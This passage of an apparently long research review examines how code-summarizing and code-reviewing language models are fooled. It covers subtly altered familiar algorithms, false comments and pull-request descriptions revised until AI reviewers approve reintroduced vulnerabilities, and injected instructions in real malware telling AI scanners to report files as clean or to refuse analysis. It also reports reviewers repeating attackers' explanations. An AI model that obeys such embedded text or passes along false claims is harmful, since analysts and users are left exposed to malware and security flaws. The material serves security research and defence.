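| Average | 89.1% | 86.3% | 16.7% |

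The paper's "success rates" measure how often a model succeeds, so a low rate means that the attack worked well. If the programs that a model got wrong before the attack stay wrong under it, an average of 16.7% corresponds to an attack success rate of about 81% (1 − 16.7/89.1). Using the control instead of the clean code as the baseline also gives 81%, so the added routine explains very little of the drop.

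Bernstein and colleagues describe their attacks as mainly targeted, but the score counts any wrong output, so it doesn't show how many wrong answers came from the model following the intended branch. The rate is also less precise than 5,000 answers per model would suggest, because all the answers involve the same ten patterns, and a different ten might have worked noticeably better or worse.

GPT-4o did worst under attack, as expected, because the search had kept only patterns that fooled it. The patterns also transferred well to Claude and Gemini, so an attacker doesn't need to know which model will read the code.

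The researchers then translated the patterns by hand from Python into C, Rust and Go. Average accuracy with the altered routine was 24.6% in C, 19.3% in Rust and 21.8% in Go, compared with about 79% in each language with the correct one. In C, the models did better with the correct routine added (79.5%) than on clean code (70.9%). An extra routine has no obvious reason to help, so small differences between these figures probably mean little. The attack's effect is far larger.

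### Is familiarity the cause?

A function name like `is_vowel` describes what the code is supposed to do, so Bernstein and colleagues tested whether misleading names could explain the results by replacing every identifier in the routines with a random string. Accuracy under attack rose only from 11.7% to 18.9%, while accuracy on the control fell from 95.2% to 87.6%. (The paper calls the first pair of figures the "attack success rate", but they make sense only as the model's rate of correct answers.) Names help the attack a little, but most of its effect remains without them, whereas the renaming attacks work through names alone.

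The control shows that the models could follow the correct routine, but they might be bad at noticing one wrong character in any code, familiar or not. Ruling this out would require testing them on a similar change to a routine they had never seen.

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025) makes a comparison of this kind, but it changes the rules of the programming language instead of the algorithms. Models received short programs along with explicit rules for the language, and had to predict the final values of the variables. One version swapped the meanings of familiar operators, and another replaced the operators with obscure symbols. On programs written by people, Qwen2.5 32B, an open model that worked step by step, got 89% of the variables right under the standard rules, 78% with the obscure symbols and 39% with the swapped meanings. Unfamiliar symbols lowered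 accuracy much less than familiar operators with new meanings, as abstraction bias would predict.

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) gave open coding models the formal rules of a language and asked them whether a program would finish or break one of the rules. Accuracy dropped sharply when the rules differed from the usual ones, and the paper concludes that the models still rely heavily on patterns from their training.

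### Summaries of web pages

Bernstein and colleagues came closest to testing summaries in an experiment on web scraping. A model received the source code of a web page and had to summarize the text a visitor would see. The researchers took pages from a public collection of code and kept only those the models could summarize reliably before any change. They then translated the patterns into JavaScript and used them to add irrelevant text, for example about pizza recipes, that never appears in a browser. They counted a summary as correct if it described the visible text and did not mention the added text.

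In a related experiment, the models had to rewrite the 50 Python functions so that they looked like another programmer's work but behaved the same. The table shows the share of summaries that were correct and the share of rewritten functions that still worked.

| Model | Summaries, control | Summaries, attack | Rewriting, control | Rewriting, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.8% | 5.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% |
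| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.2% | 14.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.4% | 15.9% | 84.6% | 45.8% |
| Average | 65.5% | 12.0% | 84.3% | 49.7% |

Under attack, 88% of the web-page summaries were wrong. That figure overstates the attack's effect, because 34.5% were already wrong when the page contained the correct routine. Summaries seem to include a page's hidden text fairly often even when the condition before it is correct. The altered detail accounts for the remaining 53.5 percentage points, which is still a large effect.

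The experiment covers only phantom logic, and the models had to describe what a page displays instead of what a program does. It doesn't measure how often a summary would omit code that actually runs, such as the upload in `save_settings`.

The effect depends on the task. GPT-4o did worst of the three models at predicting outputs and summarizing pages, but it was the least affected when rewriting code. This may be because a model can copy a faulty string into the new version without working out which branch runs.

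A summarizer can also avoid deciding whether the condition is true, which a model predicting an output must do. It can write, for example, "Encrypts the text if 'u' counts as a vowel, then writes it to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." This is accurate, and odd enough to make an analyst look again. The 16.7% is therefore a poor estimate of how many summaries of ordinary code would be correct under attack. The true share could be higher for this reason, or lower in long programs, where a brief summary has no room for conditions.

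### Warnings and stronger models

Warning the models about the attack did not help. Bernstein and colleagues repeated the output-prediction experiment with detailed standing instructions. These explained how the attack works, gave an example of a hidden bug and included an instruction to check the logic instead of trusting familiar structure. Average accuracy on the altered programs was 16.7% both with and without the warning. With it, GPT-4o and Claude did slightly worse (8.3% and 14.8%) and Gemini slightly better (27.0%). Accuracy on the control rose from 86.3% to 88.8%, so the instructions did not confuse the models in general. The models could also reason step by step before answering, so they had the chance to check each line.

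The paper's threat model assumes that the analyst uses a fast, inexpensive model and never runs the program. The researchers also tried some patterns on three reasoning models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro), which work through a problem at length before answering. These models recognised most of the patterns that had fooled the older models.

One pattern still worked, in a standard routine for raising a number to a power. The routine can also reduce the result to its remainder after division by a second number, the modulus. If the caller gives no modulus, the correct routine leaves the base unchanged. The altered version does this step in a single line, which divides the base by itself when there is no modulus and keeps the remainder, zero. The models' average accuracy fell from 100% to 13%, with Gemini at 20% and Claude at 0%. The same rewrite did not work in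 other functions the researchers tried. The pattern shows that reasoning models can be vulnerable, but one example isn't enough to estimate how often they are.

Bernstein and colleagues presented stronger evidence at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, using patterns generated by reasoning models. Accuracy fell from 97.8% on clean code to 29.0% for o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude 4 model with extended thinking, and from 89.1% to 14.0% for the three older models. The slides compare these results only with clean code and not with the correct routine, but the drop is far too large to come from the slight difficulty that the correct routine had caused in the main experiment. The reasoning models therefore seemed resistant in the first test partly because a weaker model had generated the patterns.

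The researchers also tested two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5, on 50 popular GitHub projects. The highest attack success rate they reported was 97%. The assistants could have run the code to check it, but the researchers conclude that confidence in the familiar routine kept the assistants from recognizing the need to.

### Evidence on current models

All of these models have since been superseded, and there appears to be no published replication on a model released in 2026. *Familiar Pattern Analysis Hijack* (2026), an entry in the security company Promptfoo's catalogue of attacks, states that no independent reproduction is documented. The entry also shows that people can overlook these details. It prints a routine for finding the longest stretch of text without a repeated character and states that a changed comparison sign makes the routine return 4 for "pwwkew".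 The printed code has the standard comparison sign, so it returns the correct answer, 3.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (2026) cites the attack but does not retest it. The paper groups it with methods that depend on explicit adversarial content, which it says can be stopped by cleaning the input and adding guardrails to the prompt. It is not clear that either defense would work here, because the altered vowel check contains no comment or instruction to remove, and the detailed warning, itself a prompt guardrail, made no difference to the average.

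Newer models may do better, since GPT-5.2's summaries revealed far more of Khatib and colleagues' mutations than GPT-4's did, although they had not chosen those mutations to fool a model. A fair test of a 2026 model would need new patterns generated with a model of similar strength, because reusing the patterns found with GPT-4o would probably make the newer model look safer than it is.

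## False statements in comments and descriptions

The original comment in `save_settings` was true but incomplete, because it mentioned the saving but not the upload. An attacker can also write a false comment, for example that the function is purely local, that a colleague has already approved the upload, or that `REMOTE_ADDRESS` is the user's own backup service. The attacker can put the same claims in a docstring (the description at the top of a Python function) or in the text of a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project). This text contains no instructions to the model and doesn't change how the program runs.

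### Why a summarizer uses comments

Comments often contain information that the code lacks. For example, nothing inside `save_settings` shows who controls `REMOTE_ADDRESS`. If an honest programmer's comment identifies it as a backup service, a summary is more useful if it includes this. Training also encourages models to use comments, because a good docstring is already close to the summary a user wants.

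Accurate comments also seem to help with related tasks other than summarization, though only slightly. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, asked models to find security flaws in code with and without comments. Accurate comments, which included warnings about the flaw, raised detection by one to three percentage points for four of five commercial models.

The most valuable comments are often the ones the model can't check, so a summarizer that ignored every unverifiable comment would lose the true explanation of `REMOTE_ADDRESS` along with the false one.

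Comments can mislead a model even when nobody intends it. *LLMCup* (2025), which uses language models to update old comments, describes a function that used to return a list of names and now returns true or false. When two earlier tools updated its comment, both still wrote that the function returns the list of names. This is a single example, but the output was free text, and an attacker would want this kind of error.

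### Comments that contradict the code

*CodeCrash* (Lam, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured how false text affects a model's predictions of a program's output. It used 800 short Python functions generated by a model and 479 problems based on human-written solutions. GPT-4o wrote false messages, which the researchers filtered by hand to make sure they contradicted the code, then inserted as comments or print statements. The researchers also tested hints, which made a plausible but wrong claim about the output itself.

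The table shows the average loss of accuracy for 17 models, all now superseded, when they answered without reasoning step by step.

| Change to the code | Percentage points lost |
|---|---|
| Placeholder names | 4.6 |
| Dead code | 6.5 |
| False comments | 13.5 |
| False print statements | 13.3 |
| False hints about the output | 11.1 |

Comments and print statements did almost equal damage, although Python runs only the print statements. This suggests that the content of the message matters more than its format. Some of the loss may come from the extra text itself, since the researchers compared the commented code with code that had no comments.

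The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. On the problems based on human solutions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet lost 7 points with false comments and 32 with false hints, while Gemini 2.0 Flash lost 34 with comments and 13 with hints. A model that loses little with vague false comments may therefore still lose much more with specific ones.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the losses but did not eliminate them. Three models built for long reasoning resisted most of the changes, but they used two to three times as many tokens to resolve the contradictions. One of them, QwQ-32B, produced more than 12,000 redundant tokens when given a false hint.

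### One fixed comment

Thornton's main experiment suggests that models reviewing code for security flaws are much harder to mislead. It used 100 short programs in Python, JavaScript and Java, each with one known flaw. The false comments claimed, for example, that a security team had approved the code or that another system already blocked the attack. Some also included an instruction not to report the flaw, which makes them partly a prompt injection. Eight models reviewed each program once without comments and once with the false ones.

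In the table, "lost" flaws are those a model found only without the comments, and "gained" flaws are those it found only with them. The last column shows the ASR calculated from Thornton's counts with the usual formula.

| Model | Found without comments | Lost | Gained | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95 of 100 | 1 | 0 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92 of 99 | 3 | 2 | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91 of 99 | 4 | 4 | 4.4% |
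| DeepSeek Chat | 89 of 100 | 1 | 5 | 1.1% |
| Perplexity Sonar Pro | 72 of 75 | 5 | 2 | 6.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 72 of 100 | 12 | 11 | 16.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 70 of 100 | 10 | 12 | 14.3% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 53 of 100 | 12 | 17 | 22.6% |

Thornton compared the losses with the gains and found no significant difference for any model. ASR gives a different impression because it counts only losses. DeepSeek-Coder-V2 has an ASR of 22.6% even though it found five more flaws with the false comments than without them. Many of the changes in the results of the three open models at the bottom are probably ordinary variation between runs.

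Thornton also tried more elaborate comments on 30 of the programs, including detailed records of invented reviews and citations of real security standards. These worked no better than the simpler ones.

The experiment can't rule out a small effect. Even five losses and no gains would have missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.063). The scoring could also overcount detections, because any reply containing a keyword for the flaw counted, even if the model was only repeating a comment's denial that the flaw exists. In a check of 14 replies to the elaborate comments, this happened once.

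### Comments revised until one works

ALIBI, the attack by Wu and Nita-Rotaru, achieved success rates of 91.2% to 100% with false comments. The attacker is a coding agent that writes a new C or C++ function without a necessary check for a null pointer (a pointer that refers to nothing, so using it can crash the program). The agent submits the function to a detector and reads the detector's explanation. It then looks for the assumption behind the verdict and writes a comment that contradicts that assumption, citing something outside the visible code.

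The agent can present this claim in ten formats, including a short note, a step-by-step security analysis and an invented report from an analysis tool. If all ten fail, it revises each one using the detector's replies, for up to five rounds. The table shows the ASR at three stages, calculated over the flaws each detector found in clean code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru tested the fixed comment, a one-line claim that the pointer is safe, in a separate experiment.

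| Detector and underlying model | One fixed comment | Any of ten tailored comments | After up to five rounds of revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVul (Qwen3-4B) | 10.5% | 81.7% | 97.4% |
| VulnLLM-R (Qwen2.5-7B) | 6.3% | 62.8% | 91.2% |
| Vul-RAG (GPT-4o-mini) | 2.6% | 43.2% | 95.5% |
| VulTrial (GPT-4o) | 17.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| All four combined | 8.9% | 71.6% | 95.9% |

With one fixed comment, the attack success rate was between 2.6% and 17.3%, similar to the 1% to 23% calculated from Thornton's counts. The two experiments therefore disagree much less than their headline results suggest.

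The rest of the gap can be divided roughly into three steps. The first is tailoring, which added about 23 points: the short note, the tailored format closest to the fixed comment, succeeded 32% of the time on the first try, compared with 8.9% for the fixed comment. The second is counting a function as a success if any of the ten formats worked on it. This gave a rate of 72%, about 35 points above the 37% for the best single format. The third is the five rounds of revision, which added another 24 points. The larger budget and the counting rule explain at least as much of the difference as the tailoring does.

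Revising also gives the attack more attempts, so some of those last 24 points may come from retries alone. The main experiment doesn't control for this, and VulTrial's verdicts on clean code varied between runs. But the detectors' explanations show that chance isn't the only cause. OpenVul's explanation for calling one function safe, for example, cited an invented verification report.

The format of the false claim also mattered. After revision, claims written as step-by-step analyses succeeded 81.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for claims citing invented test results. One detector's output included the objection that passing tests might not cover every situation, which is harder to raise against a claimed proof.

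### False claims in pull requests

The gap may also exist because ALIBI's detectors run on small or older models, while Thornton's included some of the strongest available in early 2026. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and revised claims on the same reviewers, which makes it possible to separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

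Researchers took 33 known flaws in 20 real projects and wrote pull requests that undid the fixes. The reviewers were Claude Code, running Anthropic models from late 2025, and CodeRabbit, a commercial review service. When the pull requests had neutral descriptions, the reviewers rejected 29 of the 33.

Fixed claims of authority or correctness barely helped the attacker. In 264 tests, they turned only one rejection into an approval, and that approval did not recur in five repeats. Some claims backfired. For example, Claude Code approved one request with a neutral description but rejected it when the description claimed an improvement that the code contradicted.

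The researchers then had a language model write arguments specific to each change and revise them after every rejection. Within ten rounds, the reviewers approved 32 of the 33 requests. Four of these had already passed with the neutral description. Excluding them, as is usual, gives an ASR of 28 out of 29, or 97%. One successful description contained a false mathematical argument that removing a security check could not expose any private records, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. In another case, CodeRabbit searched the code for a protective function, and the attacker had put the text it searched for in a comment. The only failure involved a command that runs text as code, which CodeRabbit flagged no matter what the description claimed.

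The researchers ran two further tests to see how much of revision's success came from feedback and how much from extra attempts. When they resubmitted rejected requests with the neutral description, Claude Code approved them in only 4% of its reviews and CodeRabbit in only 8%. They also took 17 requests that had succeeded only after revision and wrote ten new descriptions for each without feedback. At least one description succeeded for 7 of the 17. This comparison favours revision because the researchers chose requests where it had worked, although it had failed on only one other request. Extra attempts therefore explain part of the success, and feedback explains much of the rest.

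The strength of the model seems less important here, since Claude Code resisted nearly every fixed claim and then approved all 17 of its requests after revision. But the attacker needs a way to test the attack beforehand. Alexopoulos and colleagues ran a copy of each project's review process for less than $2 per round. Someone who can't see how a company's private summarizer responds would have to rely on fixed claims or on a similar model.

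### Claims that a model can and cannot check

ALIBI's comments worked by citing evidence outside the visible code. In *SEVRA-BENCH*, Melo, Fogliato and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in pull requests. They gave eight review agents about 1,000 pull requests that reintroduced known flaws, using 15 kinds of false description and allowing only one attempt per request.

Agents often caught false claims they could check against the change, such as a claim to have added tests when the request contained none. Claims about an earlier approval or the needs of outside software worked better, and the weaker agents rejected fewer than 35% of these requests. GLM-5, a Chinese model with mid-range results, was most vulnerable to claims of earlier approval. When it accepted a change with such a claim, it rejected the same code under other descriptions more than 80% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 and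 GPT-5.5 had high rejection rates throughout. None of the 15 descriptions was neutral, so the experiment shows which false claims work best but not how much they increase agents' errors.

A model may also fail to check a claim even when it could. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, gave models C and C++ functions with notes that appeared to come from an analysis tool. Reading the function was enough to refute any false note. They compared each false note with a true note about the same operation, which is an unusually good control.

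With true notes, DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 62 of 83 flaws. When the notes falsely claimed that the missing safety check was present, it missed ten of those 62 and found one new flaw, for a total of 53. A single fixed claim therefore had an attack success rate (ASR) of 16% (10 of 62), and unlike in Thornton's open models, gains did not cancel the losses. Four of seven newer models lost 13 to 19 percentage points.

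When notes on a repaired function falsely stated that its safety check was missing, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 67% to 79%. Liu and Gao think the false alarm prompted the model to look for the check, which it then found, whereas a reassuring note did not prompt it to look. The notes seemed to have the authority of a tool, so an ordinary comment might have less influence. However, ALIBI's invented tool reports imitate that authority.

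### Malicious scripts full of reassuring comments

Attackers already use false comments. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes scripts that the company found on its own platform in March. The scripts contained thousands of lines of comments in several languages, addressed directly to AI reviewers. The comments mostly claimed, falsely, that the code was harmless, rather than giving orders.

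Cloudflare then added between 1 and 1,000 such comments to 100 scripts it had confirmed as malicious or abusive, mostly phishing pages and tools for disguising internet traffic. Seven unnamed models judged the results in 18,400 calls. Detection varied greatly with how much of the file the comments took up.

| Share of file taken up by comments | Scripts detected |
|---|---|
| None added | 67.3% |
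| Under 1% | 53.3% |
| 1% to 10% | 77.0% |
| 25% to 50% | 97.9% |
| Over 50% | 98.9% |

File size is a simpler explanation for much of the pattern that led Cloudflare to conclude that a few comments can help malicious code evade detection, while many make detection more likely. Twenty comments make up less than 1% of a file only if the file is large, and the models missed most large files anyway. Without added comments, they detected 94.1% of scripts under 100 kilobytes but only 17.6% of those over 3 megabytes, where a few malicious lines can be lost among harmless library code.

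Cloudflare also reports detection by file size, which allows a fairer comparison. Detection, weighted by the number of scripts in each size group, averaged about 67% both without comments and with 20 reassuring comments per script. In the largest files, the comments may have helped the attacker slightly, as detection fell from 17.6% to 12.3%.

The comments did affect individual models. With 20 comments, one cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. Another's rose from 65% to 75%, and to 91% with 1,000 comments. All the scripts were malicious, so the experiment doesn't show whether models would also flag harmless scripts with this many comments.

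### Why a verdict is not a summary

Lam and colleagues scored predicted outputs, and the other experiments scored verdicts on whether code was safe or acceptable. None of these experiments measured how often a false comment makes a summary false. A false comment can change a model's prediction or verdict without making its summary false, and vice versa.

Suppose that `save_settings` is part of a program that steals data, and a false comment identifies the remote address as the user's own backup service. A model might return any of these:

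| Verdict | Summary | Verdict correct? | Summary correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | "Writes the settings to a file without checking the path." | Yes | No, it omits the upload |
| Unsafe | "Writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to the user's backup service." | Yes | No, it repeats an unsupported claim |
| Safe | "Writes the settings to a file and sends a copy to a remote address." | No | Yes |

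In the first row, the model flags something unrelated to the theft. An experiment that scored only the verdict would count this as a failed attack, even though the summary hides the upload. Correct verdicts often come with wrong explanations even without an attack. Using neutral prompts, Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the explanations behind correct "vulnerable" verdicts were wrong in 46% of cases for Claude Opus 4.5 and 71% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

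The failure in the second row may be the more likely one for a summarizer. Melo and colleagues observed that Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.4-nano often repeated the attacker's explanation in their own reviews. A reviewer that does this may still reject the code for another reason, but a summarizer that presents a false explanation as fact misinforms the reader. The errors that *ReFEree* uses to generate false summaries include wrong names, wrong types and unrelated content, many of which would not affect a safety verdict.

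In the third row, the false comment changes the model's judgement but not its description of the code. Wu and Nita-Rotaru give a similar example of a program that uses memory after releasing it. OpenVul correctly traced both steps and noted that the code would be dangerous unless another function made a copy. A false comment claimed that it did, and OpenVul changed its verdict to safe. A summary of the two visible steps could still have been accurate, since it would not have to say whether the other function makes a copy.

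Verdict-based success rates could therefore underestimate or overestimate how often attacks succeed on summaries. To test this directly, researchers could give a summarizer the same function twice, once with a true comment about the upload and once with a false one of similar length, much as Liu and Gao paired their notes. They could then score both summaries with the checklist of behaviours.

The scorer would also need a rule for claims that the summary attributes to their source, such as "According to a comment, the remote address is the user's backup service." This statement accurately describes the file even if the comment is false. It could still mislead a hurried reader, but it shows that the claim comes from whoever wrote the code, so it should have its own category.

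## Instructions addressed to the model inside the code

A false comment works only if the model treats it as true. An attacker can also put instructions to the summarizer in the code, such as which description to return or which lines to skip. This technique, called prompt injection, can work even if the model interprets the code correctly. The model may trace the upload in `save_settings` but leave it out of the summary because the file contains an instruction to do so.

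The operator's request and the code reach the model in one prompt, so an attacker can also disguise part of the code as part of the request, for example by imitating a system message.

In source code, the obvious place for instructions to the model is a comment. Compilers discard comments but keep the text strings that a program uses, and tools for analysing compiled programs extract those strings and pass them to the model. *When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) also lists symbols, section names and log messages as possible places for instructions. An AI reviewer may also read a pull request's title, description and discussion. Wherever the attacker puts the instructions, they must be in plain text for the model to read them, as Fetterman (2026) points out in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, written for the security group Cisco Talos. Defenders can therefore look for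 them too.

### Three aims and how to count them

Someone who wants to hide the upload in `save_settings` could aim for any of three results. Each needs its own definition of success and its own baseline.

| Aim | Summary if the attack works | Counts as a success if | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictate the summary | "Checks the settings for errors and reports the result." | The summary presents the attacker's description as fact | How often that description appears without the injection |
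| Suppress part of it | "Writes the settings to a file." | The summary reported the upload before the attack and now omits or denies it | How often the upload disappears after a harmless comment of the same length |
| Provoke a refusal | A statement that the model can't help with this file | The model described the unmodified code but doesn't describe the attacked code | How often the model refuses the same file without the injection |

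A program that scores dictation by searching each summary for the attacker's words can overcount successes, because a good summarizer might repeat those words when warning the reader that a comment tells AI tools to describe the function as a settings check. Santos-Grueiro's benchmark therefore doesn't count an answer as a success for the attacker if it only quotes the suspicious text or rejects it.

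For refusals, the baseline matters most when the code is malicious, because a model may decline to discuss malware whatever the comments contain. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed real injections from GitHub and found that some refusals persisted after the researchers removed the hidden text, apparently because of something in the visible content. Refusals, like abstentions, also need a separate count.

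### One summary, two results

Suppose an injected comment directs the model to describe `save_settings` as a settings check and to leave out any network activity. The summarizer returns this:

"Writes the settings to a file. A comment contains instructions for AI tools, which this summary disregards."

The attack failed as dictation, since the summary doesn't mention a settings check and even reveals the attempt. But the summary also omits the upload, so if the model had reported the upload before, the attack counts as successful suppression. An experimenter who searched only for the dictated description would record the model as robust, even though the summary doesn't tell the reader that the settings leave the computer.

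An attack's measured success rate can vary greatly depending on what counts as success. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) tested injections against models that summarize security logs, rather than code, for analysts. One kind of injection imitated the end of the log and added a ready-made conclusion. None of the resulting summaries explicitly labelled the activity benign, so the success rate by that measure was 0%. Yet 96% omitted the attack, softened its description or concluded that nobody needed to act. Requiring a constrained output format reduced that share to 38%. The paper found summarization much more vulnerable than classification, because a model writing a summary has to select which evidence to include and how to express uncertainty.

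Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) report two attack success rates (ASRs) in their malware analysis paper *ALIBI*, which is separate from Wu and Nita-Rotaru's paper of the same name. The strict ASR counts only files whose verdict changes from malicious to benign. The soft ASR also counts changes to "suspicious" or "unknown", since a lower alert level may delay the analysis.

### Alarming code that never runs

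*Acoda* (Rao, Dong and colleagues, 2026), the most detailed experiment on provoked refusals, presents them as a way to stop language models from analysing proprietary programs. It introduces eight edits that leave a program's behaviour unchanged. Four are meant to trigger a refusal: comments with alarming warnings, variable names and function names that suggest dangerous activities, and examples of insecure code in a branch that never runs. Three are meant to confuse the analysis by adding a false description, encoding strings, or moving statements into error-handling code. The last inserts the special markers that models use to end their output, to try to cut the answer short.

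In a preliminary test on ten programs, the insecure examples made two older coding models refuse in fewer than half of the runs. The end markers made one model stop in the middle of its answer and the other sometimes return unrelated code, such as an addition function in place of a sorting routine.

Acoda combines the edits with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the best candidates and builds new ones from them. It starts with versions of a program that carry one edit each. Three models with about 7 billion parameters try to restore each version to readable code, and the search scores their answers. It then adds edits to the best versions until each contains three. The score for one answer is

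[0.7 × (syntax errors + failed tests) + 0.3 × (complexity + similarity)] / 2,

where each of the four measures runs from 0 to 1. A refusal gets 1 on all four, for a total of 1. Restored code that parses but fails every test can score at most 0.65, so the search favours refusals over wrong answers.

Rao and colleagues tested Acoda on 100 Python programs and compared it with choosing at random from the same eight edits. They defined attack success rate (ASR) as the refusal rate plus the rate at which the restored code fails its tests.

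| Measure | DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | CodeGemma 7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals, random edits | 26% | 0% | 21% |
| Refusals, Acoda | 70% | 0% | 84% |
| Failed tests, random edits | 54% | 62% | 51% |
| Failed tests, Acoda | 25% | 50% | 14% |
| ASR, random edits | 80% | 62% | 73% |
| ASR, Acoda | 95% | 50% | 98% |

The search mostly replaced wrong answers with refusals. DeepSeek-Coder's refusals rose by 44 points, but its attack success rate (ASR) rose by only 15. CodeGemma never refused, and the search did worse than chance on it. The comparison also has no baseline on unmodified programs, so it doesn't show how often these small models would have failed without an attack.

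The finished programs also worked on seven models that were not used in the search, none of them newer than 2025. Google's Gemma 3 had the highest ASR, about 70%, and the larger models typically had rates between 40% and 60%. GPT-4o refused in more than 40% of cases, which Rao and colleagues attribute to strong safety training. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 recognised an inserted example of insecure code and deleted it.

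Qwen2.5-Coder had a low attack success rate (ASR) even though it often returned the obfuscated program unchanged, without analysing it. The program still worked, so it passed its tests and the attack counted as a failure.

The search also gave the lowest possible score to any answer that described the program instead of returning code, whether or not the description was true. A false summary would therefore have counted against the attack, so Acoda's ASR doesn't measure how often models produce false summaries. The search rarely chose false descriptions, and Rao and colleagues infer that such descriptions have limited effect. The scoring weakens that inference because it rewarded refusals, which false descriptions aren't designed to produce.

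### A description of the wrong program

The experiment closest to an injected summary used compiled programs. A decompiler turns a compiled program back into approximate source code, which an AI agent can then explain to an analyst. In *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents*, Crawford, Phillips and McClure (2026) attacked an agent that used the decompiler Ghidra. In each program, they hid a string containing decompiled code from a different, harmless program and text presenting that code as the correct result. This is an elaborate form of dictation, since the attacker supplies a whole false program for the model to describe.

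A genetic algorithm varied the wording around the false code until Qwen3-8B, a small open model, gave the desired answer. One of the test programs printed "Hello, World!", and its false counterpart printed Fibonacci numbers. The search stopped when the answer mentioned Fibonacci but neither "hello" nor "world". This rule covers both dictation and suppression, so it is stricter than looking for the false topic alone. However, an accurate answer could also satisfy it, such as "Prints a greeting and contains a decoy about Fibonacci numbers". In the reported results, though, the model did describe the program as printing Fibonacci numbers.

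Crawford and colleagues tried four toy programs, two with one function and two with two functions. Qwen3-8B described the wrong program every time, and so did the larger GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, although the search had never used it. In one case, the larger model listed "Hello, World!" among the strings that the program prints but did not take it into account in its conclusion. In another, it described such strings as leftovers from older code.

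Four successes out of four do not establish a high success rate. Even if the programs were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a true rate of about 40%. The paper gives no ASR and includes no tests of commercial models or realistic malware. The method is also limited because Ghidra cuts off long strings, so only a short false program fits. A person who looked at the decompiled code would easily notice so much text in one string.

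### Injections in real malware

Malware authors have been trying prompt injection since at least 2025. In June of that year, someone in the Netherlands anonymously uploaded a program to VirusTotal containing a string that instructed AI models to abandon their task and report that they had found no malware. In a test described in Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025), OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 both ignored the instruction and continued their analysis. The program looked unfinished, with resources that it set up but never used. Check Point could only speculate about the author's motives, which may have been no more than curiosity.

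Fetterman found similar text in 84 malware samples from four families, collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The earliest is a script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. It opens with a comment to AI tools that discourages them from analysing the file and describes it as a prime number generator. The same comment later appeared word for word in nine other scripts by at least four actors. This copying shows that attackers think the comment is worth including, but not that it works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs, and the average across all techniques would be lower.

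The Hades packages of June 2026 brought the idea to wider attention. According to Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution*, attackers compromised 37 package files across 19 Python packages. Each attack relied on a JavaScript file that steals credentials and begins with a long comment, which JavaScript never executes. Two security companies described the comment differently. StepSecurity reported an order to ignore the code below and certify the package as clean, which is dictation. Socket, quoted at length in Schneier's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026), reported fake system instructions and content meant to violate a model's safety policy, including text about nuclear and biological weapons, which would be an attempt to provoke a refusal. The companies may have examined different variants of the file, since Zscaler lists two, or one comment may serve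 both purposes.

The companies' analyses show that the comment exists, has no effect on the running program and precedes the malware, but not how often it worked. Socket judged that such text can cause refusals or confusion in weak systems that pass the start of a file straight to a model, and that conventional detection still works. Zscaler lists a false clean verdict as "observed", but its evidence is the instruction itself, with no example of a scanner following it.

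The only reported effect comes from a user of the social network X, who asked an Anthropic Fable model to scan the file and got a message that the chat had been paused. Tom's Hardware's *New malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* calls this "by no means scientific". It was a single attempt, and the report mentions no second scan with the comment removed, so the malware itself may have triggered the pause.

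Zscaler advises sending any file that a scanner refuses to analyse for further checks, so that a refusal never counts as a pass.

Attackers have continued to use the technique. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used against a target in Ukraine. One comment in the script is a request for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET explains the comment's purpose but doesn't report measuring its effect. ESET also mentions a JavaScript package that repeats one phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once) before the malicious part. This kind of suppression needs no instruction, because the model can't describe code it never receives.

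### Text in pull requests

A 2026 disclosure showed that attackers can also hijack an AI reviewer through text around the code. Security engineer Aonan Guan, working with two researchers at Johns Hopkins University, called the method "Comment and Control". The researchers hijacked agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub through pull-request titles, issue text and comments, according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. In the attack on GitHub's agent, they hid the instructions in an HTML comment. The companies confirmed the findings.

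The demonstrated harm was credential theft, not a false summary, and the report gives no success rate. However, a pull-request title could change the content of a review by making Anthropic's security reviewer publish stolen credentials as if they were one of its findings. A title could affect a summary of the proposed change in the same way.

Anthropic responded by blocking one of the agent's tools. This limits the actions a hijacked agent can take, but a hijacked summarizer can still write a misleading summary because that requires no tools. Google added protective instructions to its prompt, and GitHub classified the problem as a known limitation of the architecture.

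### How often current models obey

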